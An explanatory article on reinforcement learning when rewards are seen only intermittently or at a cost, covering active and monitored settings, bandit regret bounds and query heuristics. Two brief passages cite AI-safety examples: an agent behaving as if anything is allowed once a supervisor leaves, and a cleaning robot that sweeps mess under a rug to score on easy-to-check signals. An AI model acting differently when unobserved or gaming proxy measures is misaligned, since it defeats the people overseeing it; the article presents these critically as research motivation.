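# Deep reinforcement learning when rewards are observed only intermittently or at a cost

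## What does it mean to learn when most rewards go unseen?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number, called the reward, that scores the action, and adjusts its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. The standard theory assumes that the agent sees the reward after every action, at no cost. In practice, someone may have to read an answer, examine a patient or run a laboratory test to determine the reward, and doing this after every action is too expensive. Research on unobserved rewards studies this case, in which every action still earns a reward but the agent sees only some of the rewards.

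Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, motivate the problem with a medical trial. Two treatments are cheap to give, but evaluating whether a treatment worked costs £5,000 per patient. After 200 evaluations, which cost £1 million, the treatments' average results are almost equal, and the doctors must decide whether to pay for another evaluation. A standard learning algorithm cannot make this decision because the problem it solves does not include the cost of observing an outcome.

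In other fields, too, attempts are easy to generate but costly to evaluate. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Which Rewards Matter?*. A language model can easily produce billions of tokens (word fragments), but reliable human judgements of them are slow and costly to collect. Drug discovery software can list billions of candidate molecules, but confirming that one is safe and binds to its target takes weeks of laboratory work and thousands of dollars.

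### The working parts

At each step the agent observes a state, which describes its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then produces a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Many formulations discount later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. This setup is called a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The simplest version has a single state and is known as a multi-armed bandit, after a row of slot machines. The medical trial is a bandit with two arms, since every new patient presents the same choice between two treatments.

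A value function gives the return an agent can expect from a state if it follows a certain policy. The Q-function gives the same expectation for taking a particular action first and following the policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-function of the best policy would only have to pick the action with the highest entry. Q-learning estimates those entries from experience. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′. It then changes its estimate as follows, where α is a small learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions available in s′:

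Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

In an example update, the current estimate is 5, the reward is 2, the best next value is 4, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. The target is 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so the estimate moves from 5 to 5 + 0.1 × (5.6 − 5) = 5.06.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of learning a table of values. The agent runs its policy, compares the return it got with the return it normally expects, and makes the actions that did better than expected more probable. Deep reinforcement learning applies either method with a neural network in place of a table. The network applies what it has learnt in one state to similar states, which a table with a separate entry for each state cannot do. This matters when rewards are missing, because the network may be able to estimate a reward it has never seen, though the estimate may be wrong.

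### A blank is not a zero

Both families of methods need the reward r. When the agent does not see the reward, Schulze and Evans write ⊥ in its place, and the Q-learning formula cannot be calculated. Replacing ⊥ with zero makes the calculation possible but changes the result. In the example above, the target drops from 5.6 to 3.6, and the estimate falls to 4.86 when it should have risen. The agent can still learn how the environment behaves without seeing any rewards, because it knows which state it was in, what it did and where it ended up.

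Schulze and Evans stress that rewards the agent does not observe still count in full towards its return. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who hands out rewards and then leaves the room. The agent no longer sees the rewards, but its task has not changed, because the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. An agent that acts as if anything is allowed while the supervisor is away is therefore pursuing the wrong goal.

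Sparse rewards are one of three better-known difficulties that resemble this one. They are visible but mostly zero. In chess, for example, a program may receive nothing until the game ends, but those zeros are the true rewards. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, show how this differs from unseen rewards using a corridor with a small coin at the left end, a large coin at the right, and empty cells between. An agent that enters an empty cell and sees a zero learns that the cell is empty. In their second version, the agent sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a costly button. If it picks up a coin without pushing the button, the coin still counts towards its score, but the agent learns nothing about the coin's value.

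Making the visible rewards plentiful does not help either. Parisi and colleagues also consider a corridor in which every empty cell carries a visible penalty that grows with distance from the large coin. An agent that assumes the best about anything it has not checked still goes for the small coin, because it is nearer and ends the penalties sooner, and the agent never discovers its mistake.

When rewards are delayed, the agent has to work out which earlier action earned them. In the trial, a delayed reward is like the result of a follow-up appointment in six months, whereas the reward goes unobserved if nobody books the appointment. Noisy rewards are visible but inaccurate, as when a tired doctor misreads a scan. If the errors are too high as often as too low, averaging many readings removes them, but blanks leave nothing to average. Work on unobserved rewards usually assumes that the agent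 sees either the true reward or a blank, with no such errors. Even then, the true reward can vary by chance. The same treatment may cure one patient and fail the next, so one observation is rarely enough to tell what an action is worth.

### Who decides what the agent sees

In active reinforcement learning the agent decides. At each step it chooses an action and also whether to see the reward, and each look costs a fixed amount c, the query cost. Its return is the sum, over all steps, of the reward r_t minus c for each query:

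Return = Σ (r_t − c · q_t), with q_t = 1 if the agent looks at step t and 0 if it does not

Suppose five patients in the trial each receive a treatment worth £20,000 if it works and nothing if it fails. The agent pays to evaluate the second and fourth patients.

| Patient | True reward | Query cost | What the agent sees | Contribution to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20,000 | none | ⊥ | £20,000 |
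| 2 | £0 | £5,000 | £0 | −£5,000 |
| 3 | £20,000 | none | ⊥ | £20,000 |
| 4 | £20,000 | £5,000 | £20,000 | £15,000 |
| 5 | £0 | none | ⊥ | £0 |

The return is £60,000 − 2 × £5,000 = £50,000, but the agent knew about only £20,000 of the reward, along with the £10,000 it spent on evaluations. With the same treatments, the return would have been £35,000 if it had evaluated all five patients and £60,000 if it had evaluated none. Observing a reward never improves the return from the current step, so it is worthwhile only if the knowledge leads to better choices for later patients. The expected size of that improvement is the value of information. When c is very large compared with the returns at stake, the agent should never observe rewards and should rely on its prior beliefs. When c is tiny, it can always observe them and use an ordinary algorithm, so the difficult cases are those in between.

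Some researchers limit how many rewards the learner can observe instead of penalizing it for each observation. Chaudhari and colleagues start from recorded experience without rewards and let the learner request rewards for a limited number of states. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies selective requests for true labels to language model training. A label here is one observed true reward, such as one graded answer.

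In the second scheme, the learner cannot choose which rewards it sees. It sees each one with probability p, the observation rate, independently of everything else. A trial that evaluates one patient in ten, chosen by lot, has p = 0.1 and spends £500 per patient on average. It matters a lot whether p applies to steps or to episodes. In a task with 200 steps per episode, revealing 10% of steps gives about 20 scattered rewards per episode, and the learner will almost never see a complete return. Revealing 10% of episodes gives a complete return from one episode in ten and no rewards from the other nine. Both reveal the same share of rewards, but a policy-gradient method that works from whole returns can use the complete returns directly, while the scattered rewards need some correction first.

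*Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026) drops the strong assumption of independence and allows the chance of seeing a reward to depend on the reward itself. Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients, but 80% of the cured return for evaluation and only 20% of the others do. The treatment then appears to work for 80% of the patients who return. Collecting more data of this kind makes the learner more confident in the wrong figure.

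The third scheme puts a second process, the monitor, between the environment and the agent. In a monitored Markov decision process, the environment and the monitor each have their own states and actions, and the agent acts on both at once. The monitor's current state and the agent's monitor action determine whether the agent sees the true reward or ⊥. The monitor also gives the agent a separate reward, often negative, and the agent's goal is to maximise the sum of both rewards, seen or not. In the corridor with the button, the monitor is either on or off. While it is on, the agent sees what the coins are worth and loses one point per step. While it is off, the agent sees ⊥ instead. An agent that already knows where the large coin is does best by walking to it with the monitor off, even though it won't see the reward.

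The monitor's state can be much less convenient to change than a switch. It might be a measuring device's battery level or an expert's location, and the agent may then need a long sequence of actions to see a reward. In the trial, the agent might have to schedule patients for the days when a specialist is in the clinic.

This scheme includes the others as special cases. In active reinforcement learning, the monitor has an "ask" action with a penalty of c, and in random observation, it reveals the reward with a fixed probability whatever the agent does. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) note in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* that ordinary reinforcement learning is the case with one monitor state, one monitor action, no monitor reward and every environment reward visible. The scheme also allows monitors that never reveal certain rewards, which may leave the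 agent unable to tell which policy is best.

A separate line of work penalizes the agent for observing the state rather than the reward. Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020), in *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, give the example of a doctor who decides which tests to run on a suspicious skin blemish before choosing a treatment. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, point out that an agent may have to keep observing states indefinitely because they keep changing unpredictably, whereas it can stop observing rewards once it has learnt their averages.

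### Two proposals from 2016

The query cost comes from *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a short workshop paper by David Krueger, Jan Leike, Owain Evans and John Salvatier. They presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2016 and posted it online in 2020. They had in mind tasks such as driving in a busy city or holding a conversation, where people recognise good behaviour but can hardly write down a formula for it. A person can instead score only the actions the agent takes, as it takes them. That is still a lot of work, so the agent should ask for a score only when it is worth the person's effort.

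Krueger and colleagues assumed, for simplicity, that the reward appears without delay and that the agent can ask only about its current action, not about past or imagined ones. The first assumption requires a person to be always on call, which is itself expensive, and it fails when the agent acts much faster than a person can judge.

The other 2016 proposal came from research on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that cleans an office. Its designers want it to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but no user will do that for every training example. The designers instead use signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt, and the robot can score well on those by sweeping the mess under the rug.

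As one framework for the problem they propose "semi-supervised reinforcement learning", in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes while its performance on all of them counts. They describe a random version and an active version, and consider the active one more interesting. (The name has a second meaning: *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies it to an agent that can evaluate its reward in some settings and never in others.)

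The first experiment they suggest uses simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and shows the agent its reward on a random 10% of episodes. They ask, "can we still learn nearly as quickly as if it were provided every episode?" They thought success was quite likely because the tasks are so simple. The next step would be Atari video games, where the agent might ask how many points it got when a certain enemy ship blew up. After that would come tasks with more complex rewards, which a human might provide directly.

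"Nearly as quickly" is a demanding standard. A learner could simply discard the episodes without rewards and train on the rest, but Amodei and colleagues expected this to be very slow. Suppose the medical trial would need 1,000 patients if doctors evaluated every one, and those evaluations would cost £5 million. A learner that discards nine patients in ten needs 10,000 patients to collect the same 1,000 evaluations, so it spends the same £5 million and treats 9,000 more people. A learner that meets the 10% standard needs little more than 1,000 patients and about 100 evaluations, which cost £500,000. It can only achieve this saving by learning from the patients whose outcomes it never saw.

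## How much does it cost, in theory, to see fewer rewards?

Theorists have answered Amodei and colleagues' question about learning from 10% of the rewards most completely for the multi-armed bandit, here with K arms. A bandit step produces only a reward, so the learner learns nothing from a step whose reward it doesn't see. The bandit results therefore show how much missing rewards hurt a learner that has no other information.

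Theorists measure the loss from seeing fewer rewards as regret, which is how far a learner's score falls below that of always pulling the best arm and never paying to see a reward. Krueger and colleagues define it as follows, where μ* is the average reward of the best arm, E is the expected value, and the sum runs over all n steps, with n called the horizon.

Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − r_t + c · q_t) ]

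An arm's gap, Δ, is how far its average reward falls below μ*. Each pull of that arm adds Δ to the regret on average, and each query adds c. In the medical trial, count a cure as 1 and a failure as 0. A cure is worth £20,000, so the £5,000 evaluation gives c = 0.25. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other cures 50%. If the doctors give the worse one to 100 patients and evaluate 200 patients in all, the regret is 100 × 0.1 + 200 × 0.25 = 60 cures, or £1.2 million, and most of it comes from the evaluations.

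### Free observation at random

Suppose first that observations are free, but the learner sees each reward only with probability p. To tell two arms apart, it must estimate their averages with errors smaller than the gap Δ between their mean rewards. The error of an average over m rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so the learner needs about 1/Δ² observed rewards from each arm. (These estimates omit a constant and a factor that grows with the logarithm of n.) For a gap of 0.1, it needs about 100 observations per arm, and at p = 0.1 it has to pull an arm about 1,000 times to collect them. In general, it pulls the worse arm about 1/(pΔ²) times and loses Δ each time, so its regret is about 1/(pΔ). For a fixed gap, seeing a tenth of the rewards multiplies regret by 10.

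The worst case grows more slowly. A learner does not know the gap in advance, so theorists often ask how much it can lose on the hardest problem of a given length. Large gaps are quick to detect. Very small gaps are almost impossible to detect, but they do little harm, because pulling the wrong arm on every step costs only nΔ. The hardest gap lies where the two costs are equal. With K arms, this means K/(pΔ) = nΔ, which gives:

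Hardest gap = √(K/(pn)), worst-case regret ≈ √(Kn/p)

With two arms, 10,000 steps and every reward observed, the hardest gap is 0.014 and the regret is about 141. At p = 0.1, the hardest gap is 0.045 and the regret is about 447, which is √10, or 3.2, times as much. The factor is smaller than 10 because the two regrets are for problems with different gaps. With a gap of 0.014, the regret can't exceed 141 even if the learner never sees a reward.

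Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome*, prove that this rate is correct up to a logarithmic factor. Their learner is a version of the upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB), which pulls whichever arm has the highest average that is still plausible given the data. It ignores missing rewards and has a worst-case regret of at most order √(Kn log n/p). They also prove that every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least of order √(Kn/p). Their proof uses problems in which one arm is slightly better than the others, which are identical. A pull provides information about the better arm only when the learner sees the reward, so the information per pull falls in proportion to p. In their simulation, with ten arms and 10,000 steps, regret grew faster at lower observation rates, but they tested only rates between 0.5 and 1.

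When observation rates differ between arms, the effect on the learner can be worse than the average rate suggests. The upper bound then contains the average of 1/p over the arms instead of 1/p. If the learner sees 50% of one arm's rewards and 5% of another's, the average of 1/p is (2 + 20)/2 = 11, the same as for a uniform rate of about 9%, although the average rate is 27.5%. The lower bound is weaker and corresponds to a uniform rate of 27.5%, so the true effect lies somewhere between the two bounds.

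All of this assumes that the chance of seeing a reward does not depend on its size. Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients. The other cures 50% overall, 80% of the half without side effects and 20% of the half with them. If everyone without side effects returns for evaluation but only a fifth of the others do, the second treatment appears to cure 70%. A learner that ignores side effects settles on it and loses an average of 0.1 cures per patient for the rest of the trial. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that any learner without access to a variable like side effects, which is linked to both the reward and the chance of seeing it, can suffer regret proportional to n. In their simulation of this case, ordinary UCB had almost linear regret even though it saw between 80% and 100% of the rewards in every group.

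### Paid observation

Now suppose that the learner can see any reward it likes for a price c, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. A simple plan is to query each arm m times and then pull the arm with the best average for the rest of the horizon without looking. The queries cost cKm. Each average is then wrong by about 1/√m, so the learner may settle on an arm that is worse than the best by about that much, which costs up to about n/√m over the whole horizon. The total is:

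Regret ≈ cKm + n/√m

More queries raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest where its derivative with respect to m, cK − n/(2m^(3/2)), equals zero:

m = (n/(2cK))^(2/3), regret ≈ 1.9 · (cK)^(1/3) · n^(2/3)

For n = 10,000, K = 2 and c = 2, this gives m = 1,250^(2/3), or about 116 queries per arm. The learner queries the reward on 232 steps, about 2% of the total. The queries cost 464 and a wrong choice loses up to about 929, so the regret is up to about 1,393. Querying at every step would cost 20,000, twice the largest possible total reward.

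The best fraction of steps to query falls as the horizon grows, in proportion to 1/n^(1/3):

| Horizon n | Queries per arm | Total queries | Share of steps queried | Estimated regret per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 | 50 | 5.0% | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 116 | 232 | 2.3% | 0.14 |
| 100,000 | 539 | 1,077 | 1.1% | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.5% | 0.03 |

A longer horizon justifies more queries because the learner uses the answer for longer, but each query reduces the error by less than the one before. A horizon 100 times as long therefore justifies only about 22 times as many queries. In the medical trial, where c = 0.25, the formula gives about 928 evaluations for 10,000 patients, or 9%. These would cost £4.6 million, compared with £50 million for evaluating everyone, and the possible loss from choosing the wrong treatment would be about £9.3 million.

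### Why a price changes the growth rate

In an ordinary bandit, a learner needs about 1/Δ² pulls to tell apart two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ. Each pull of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the regret is about 1/Δ. If observing a reward costs c, however close the arms are, the same comparison costs about c/Δ². It is worth making only if this is less than nΔ, the loss from choosing the worse arm for the whole horizon of n rounds. The two are equal at Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), which is about 0.06 for n = 10,000 and c = 2, and below this gap the learner does better to guess.

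Krueger and colleagues place the problem within partial monitoring, the general theory of games in which the feedback may not reveal the reward. An active bandit is a partial monitoring game with 2K actions, because the learner can pull each arm with or without looking. When a game has two possible outcomes and an adversary chooses between them, worst-case regret grows in one of four ways:

| Class | Growth of regret | Value at n = 10,000 | Value at n = 1,000,000 | Example |
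|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 | 0 | One action is best whatever happens |
| Easy | n^(1/2) | 100 | 1,000 | Ordinary bandit |
| Hard | n^(2/3) | 464 | 10,000 | Bandit with a query cost |
| Hopeless | n | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | The learner never sees any relevant feedback |

When rewards are observed at random for free, regret grows at the same rate as in the easy class for any p above zero, because a low p only multiplies the regret by a constant. Charging for observations raises the exponent in the growth rate, so even a small price eventually causes a larger loss than a low observation rate. By the rough formulas above, with two arms, a price of c = 0.01 causes a smaller loss than free observation at p = 0.1 up to a horizon of about 440,000 steps, and a larger loss after that.

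Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023) prove in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* that every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order c^(1/3) · n^(2/3), so the simple plan's worst-case rate of n^(2/3) cannot be improved. They consider K coins, one of which lands heads slightly more often than the others, by an amount proportional to (c/n)^(1/3). A learner that makes too few queries to find this coin reliably loses a little on most steps, while one that makes enough queries incurs about the same total loss in query costs. The constants in the proof are useful only for more than six arms, but the partial monitoring result gives the same dependence on n for smaller problems.

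*Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning* (Efroni, Merlis and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner allowed B queries has a worst-case regret of at least order n√(K/B). If the learner divides its queries equally among the arms, B = Km and the bound becomes n/√m, the second term in the sum above. If it can query a fraction p of all steps, B = pn and the bound becomes √(Kn/p), the same as for random observation. Choosing when to observe rewards therefore does not improve the worst-case growth rate in a bandit, though it can help a great deal on easier problems.

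### Query first, then stop

The simple plan makes all its queries at the start, and Krueger and colleagues explain why the optimal plan does too. Suppose the learner decides at step 500 that another query is not worth its cost. At step 501 it has no new information and one fewer step in which to use what a query would reveal. A query is therefore worth no more than it was at step 500, so the learner should not make one then or at any later step. Efroni and colleagues prove a related result for a fixed limit on queries. For any policy that makes at most B queries, there is one that makes B queries in the first B steps and has the same expected regret.

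This argument holds only if the learner faces the same choice at every step. Efroni and colleagues construct a counterexample with two kinds of situation, pictured here as two kinds of patient. The allowance grows by one query on about half of the steps. An adversary sends a patient of the first kind whenever the allowance grows and one of the second kind otherwise. A learner that uses each query as soon as it arrives never sees a reward from the second kind, and its regret is at least n/4. To prevent this, they have the learner query only when its uncertainty about the chosen arm is large compared with √(K/B). In a plain bandit, this amounts to reserving an equal share of the allowance for each arm.

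Stopping for good also fails if the rewards themselves can change. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, study a bandit in which an adversary sets the rewards. If the learner stopped looking at a predictable time, the adversary could make its favourite arm bad from then on. In their version, the learner may pay c to see the reward of any arm, including arms it did not pull, and may buy several observations in one round. Their algorithm has a worst-case regret of at most order:

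(cK ln K)^(1/3) · n^(2/3) + √(n ln K)

The first term depends on c, K and n in the same way as the simple plan, apart from the logarithm. At c = 0 only the second term remains, because the learner can look at every arm in every round. Lower bounds in the same paper match these rates up to logarithmic factors. An adversary therefore forces the learner to keep looking but hardly changes the worst-case rate. Real rewards may be neither fixed nor adversarial, and a learner may not know which case it is in. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) gives one algorithm for paid observations that handles both cases.

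### Deciding when to stop

The formula sets m for the worst-case gap between the two treatments' cure rates. If one treatment cures 90% of patients and the other 10%, the doctors can stop long before evaluating each one 116 times. An adaptive learner would use the results so far to decide whether to continue.

In principle, the learner could calculate the best decision exactly. When each reward is 0 or 1, its knowledge consists of how many ones and zeros it has seen from each arm. With K arms and n steps, there are 2K counts of up to n each, so there are on the order of n^(2K) possible states of knowledge. Dynamic programming finds the best decision for each state by working backwards from the last step. With 10,000 steps, there are about 10^16 states for two arms and about 10^48 for six, so the method is useless in practice.

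The usual shortcuts for bandits do not help much either. UCB pulls the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, and Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Both try actions that might turn out to be best, but observing a reward is never best on the current step, so neither method can determine when to observe. A greedy rule compares c with the expected benefit of one more observation. After a few dozen observations, one more will rarely change which arm is ahead, so its expected benefit is almost zero and the rule stops observing too early. Twenty more might well change which arm is ahead, so a good rule has to value them together.

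The mind-changing cost heuristic of Krueger and colleagues does this approximately. It estimates how many queries in a row, m̂, it would take for the second-best arm to catch up with the leader:

m̂ = 2 · ((T + 1) · Δ̂)², rounded up and at least 1

T is the number of times the learner has observed an arm, and Δ̂ is its estimated gap. The heuristic uses the arm with the smallest result. The square comes from the behaviour of random sums. Closing the gap takes a surplus of about (T + 1) · Δ̂ good results, and a sum of random ups and downs needs roughly the square of that number of steps to drift so far. The learner then compares the price of these queries with L, the regret it expects if it commits to the leading arm now and never looks again. It keeps querying as long as:

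c · m̂ < β · L

The constant β controls how readily the learner queries. Suppose it has seen 19 results from the second-best arm and estimates a gap of 0.1. Then m̂ = 2 × (20 × 0.1)² = 8. If committing now would lose an expected 0.01 per step over 10,000 steps, L is 100. With β = 1 and c = 2, the queries would cost 16, which is less than L, so the learner keeps querying. With c = 50, they would cost 400, so it commits to the leading arm.

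Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic on bandits with a horizon of 10,000 at these two query costs. One competitor queried at step t with probability 1/t, which comes to about ten queries in 10,000 steps. Another stopped querying once its underlying bandit algorithm selected only one arm. Both ignored c and sometimes did badly as a result. A third competitor, the knowledge gradient, estimated the value of several further queries at once. The heuristic never quite beat the best competitor at either cost, but it was more consistent across the two. In a separate test with six arms and c = 2, it had slightly lower average regret than a learner with a stopping time fixed in advance. It was also much less sensitive to the choice of β than the other learner was to its stopping time. This matters because choosing the best stopping time in advance requires knowing the gaps.

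The heuristic has no regret guarantee, but Tucker and colleagues provide two algorithms that do. Fixed-N runs an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret after N steps is at most A√N, for some constant A, and observes only the first N rewards. By then the average regret per step is at most A/√N, and it is assumed not to get worse. Total regret plus the cost of observing rewards is therefore at most cN + nA/√N, which is smallest when N is (nA/(2c))^(2/3). Worth-it-Width also stops observing rewards early if the data separate the arms, or if no other arm can plausibly beat the chosen one by more than a threshold proportional to (c/n)^(1/3), again with a logarithmic factor.

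Such guarantees require more queries than the simple formula gives. For UCB, Tucker and colleagues use A = 8√(K log(Kn/δ)), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With two arms, 10,000 steps, c = 1 and δ = 0.05, Fixed-N would query about 3,500 steps, while the simple formula gives fewer than 400. Both numbers grow at the same rate, and the difference comes entirely from the constants and logarithms that the rough estimates leave out.

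Their third algorithm, Delta Max Regret, requests a reward whenever one more observation would lower an upper bound on future regret by more than c. In tests with two arms, c = 1 and horizons from 1,000 to 100,000, it did at least as well as Worth-it-Width. Its results against the mind-changing cost heuristic were mixed. The heuristic committed earlier and was much more likely to commit to the wrong arm, which lost little reward when the gap between the arms was small or the horizon short. Delta Max Regret did better with larger gaps and longer horizons.

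Delta Max Regret can also request rewards only in some situations. Tucker and colleagues tested this on records of which articles Yahoo! had shown on its front page, with 20 articles to choose from at each step and query costs of 0.01 and 0.1. Over 1,000 steps, the algorithm matched a regression model that was trained on all the data at no query cost. Fixed-N did poorly because it requested more rewards than it needed.

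### Easy problems and ties

The n^(2/3) rate describes the hardest problem for each horizon. On a fixed problem, a good learner can do far better as the horizon grows. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Merlis, Efroni and Mannor, 2021) shows that if a single arm is best, about log n/Δ² queries per arm are enough to keep regret low. A learner that queries at every step has a total query cost of cn, so its regret grows linearly even if c is tiny.

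If two arms tie for best, a logarithmic number of queries is no longer enough for standard families of rewards. The learner can never rule out a difference between them too small to have shown up yet, so it has to keep checking, and it uses the most queries on a choice that doesn't affect its score. A learner with a query cost can avoid this by ignoring gaps below a size set in advance, as Worth-it-Width does.

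BuFALU, the algorithm of Merlis and colleagues, keeps a range of plausible averages for each arm. It compares the arm whose range has the highest lower end with that arm's most promising rival, and pulls and queries whichever has the wider range. Pulling the rival is necessary because UCB soon pulls worse-looking arms too rarely to confirm that they are worse. Tucker and colleagues saw this in tests, where a version of UCB that queried until the ranges separated did about as badly as one that never stopped querying.

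Merlis and colleagues ran BuFALU for 100,000 steps on two arms, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. It made about 1/150 as many queries as the competing algorithms. Its regret before query costs was four times theirs, because separating the ranges required more pulls of the worse arm, but with query costs included, its regret was lower at any cost above 0.0025 per query. When they added a second arm that always gave 1, BuFALU made as many queries as its competitors.

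### When the agent also has to learn its environment

Efroni and colleagues extend their analysis from bandits to tasks with many states and H steps per episode. The agent sees every state it visits without querying, and chooses which rewards to query. They prove that one query per episode is enough to give worst-case regret of the same order as seeing all H rewards. With 200 steps per episode, the agent would see only 0.5% of the rewards. In a bandit, seeing that fraction would multiply worst-case regret by √200, or about 14.

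The agent has to learn where its actions lead as well as what rewards they bring. In the worst case, learning where they lead takes so many episodes that querying one well-chosen reward per episode is enough to learn the rewards in the same time. If the agent knows that most rewards are zero, it needs even fewer queries. The guarantee covers only the order of growth, applies to an agent that keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, and requires the agent to query the rewards it is most uncertain about.

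## How should an agent decide which rewards to pay for?

The agent in Efroni and colleagues' analysis queries the rewards it is most uncertain about. That is enough for a worst-case guarantee, but in a task with many states, an agent can be very uncertain about a reward that doesn't affect what it should do. Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small tasks, Late Fork and Early Fork. In both, the agent chooses between two actions at one state, the fork, and has only one available action at every other state.

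### Rewards that cannot change a decision

In Late Fork, the agent walks along a corridor to a fork at the end. Suppose the corridor has two steps, and the agent has no idea whether the reward at each is 0 or 1. It collects both rewards whichever branch it then takes, so observing them doesn't help it choose a branch, and it should query only at the fork. In Early Fork, the fork comes first and each branch is its own corridor. Every reward after the fork counts towards only one branch and could determine which branch is better, so the agent should query everywhere.

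Krueger and colleagues call a step unavoidable if every policy passes through it, like the opening position in chess, which occurs exactly once per game. An agent should never buy the reward of an unavoidable step. If an episode has 200 steps and the only decision comes at the last one, an agent that queries every step pays 200 times as much as it needs to. The same applies to states that the agent could avoid but has no reason to. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot choosing between two routes that both pass a cherry. The robot doesn't need to ask what the cherry is worth.

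To recognise unavoidable steps, the agent has to know where its actions lead. It sees states for free, so it can learn this before paying to observe rewards. Krueger and colleagues note that the best agent sometimes does so.

Choosing carefully which rewards to query can save an agent many queries. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) tests this on a simulated two-step task with 20 states. An agent that chose its queries reached a given accuracy with far fewer of them than one that picked queries at random from the same experience.

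### Why standard exploration never pays to look

A query cost turns every action into two, one with a query and one without. Both versions earn the same reward and lead to the same next state, so under the best policy their values differ only by the price:

Q*(s, a with query) = Q*(s, a without query) − c

Q-learning picks the action with the highest entry. If c = 0.5 and an action is worth 0.8, the entry for the version with a query should be 0.3, so the agent chooses the version without one. A query helps the agent choose better later, but the formula cannot account for this benefit because s describes only the agent's situation in the task, not what the agent knows. Many Q-learning agents sometimes take random actions, some of which will be queries. But as the entries become more accurate, the agent more consistently avoids querying on all its other steps, and it fails if some actions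 need many queries.

Optimistic methods fail for a different reason. An optimistic agent replaces each uncertain reward with the highest plausible value and plans as if these values were correct. Under that assumption, a query costs c and reveals nothing, so the best plan never includes one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent carries out its plan, sees a lower reward than expected and reduces its estimate. Here it sees ⊥, so its estimate does not change and it repeats the same plan indefinitely.

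When there are many states, Thompson sampling draws a whole task at random, instead of a value for each arm, and follows the best plan for that task. The agent treats every reward in the drawn task as known, so the plan never includes a query.

Optimism and Thompson sampling only take actions that might be the best available, which can reduce the reward they earn even when observation is free. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) describes a bandit in which one of K arms gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. An extra arm gives 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning arm. The extra arm never gives more than 0.5, so it is never the best choice, but a single pull identifies the winner. Neither method ever pulls it. With K = 100, they try the other arms one at a time and lose about 50 units of reward on average, while an agent that pulls the extra arm first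 loses less than 1. *The End of Optimism?* (2016) proves a similar result for linear bandits, in which one arm's reward carries information about the others. The long-run regret of optimistic methods can exceed the lowest achievable regret by an arbitrarily large factor.

### Value of information with many states

An agent that pays for rewards therefore needs a separate estimate of what a query is worth. Krueger and colleagues compare two agents, one that knows the average reward R(s, a) of taking action a in state s and one that does not. Each follows the policy that looks best given what it knows. The value of information is the expected difference between their returns per episode, averaged over all the environments that the agent considers possible:

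VOI(s, a) = expected value of [ return of the informed agent − return of the ignorant agent ]

Suppose the left branch of a fork always gives a reward of 0.6, and the right branch gives either 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. An agent that doesn't know the right branch's reward expects 0.5 from it, so it goes left and earns 0.6. An agent that knows the reward goes right when it is 0.9 and left when it is 0.1, earning 0.75 on average. The value of information is therefore 0.15 per episode. If a step is unavoidable, knowing its reward doesn't change the agent's policy, so the value is zero.

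The agent then sets the number of times to query each state and action:

N(s, a) = k · E · VOI(s, a) / c

Here E is the number of episodes left, and k is a constant that controls how readily the agent queries. With c = 0.5 and k = 1, the example gives N = 100 × 0.15 / 0.5 = 30 when 100 episodes are left, and N = 3 when 10 are left. Thirty queries would cost 15, which is all the information is worth over 100 episodes. With k = 1, the agent therefore makes a net gain only if its estimate of the information's value falls as it learns, so that it stops querying well before the limit.

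The rule uses the value of knowing R(s, a) exactly. A single observation of a reward that varies by chance is worth less and can be worth nothing, which is why the greedy rule for bandits stops too early. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* gives an example with two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 half of the time. The second gives a reward of 1 either three quarters or one quarter of the time, and the agent assigns the three-quarters case a probability of, say, 0.2. One success on the second arm raises its expected reward from 0.35 to only 0.46, so the agent would still choose the first arm. A second success would raise it to 0.60, and the agent would switch. An agent that values one observation at a time never tries the second arm and loses an average of 0.05 per step.

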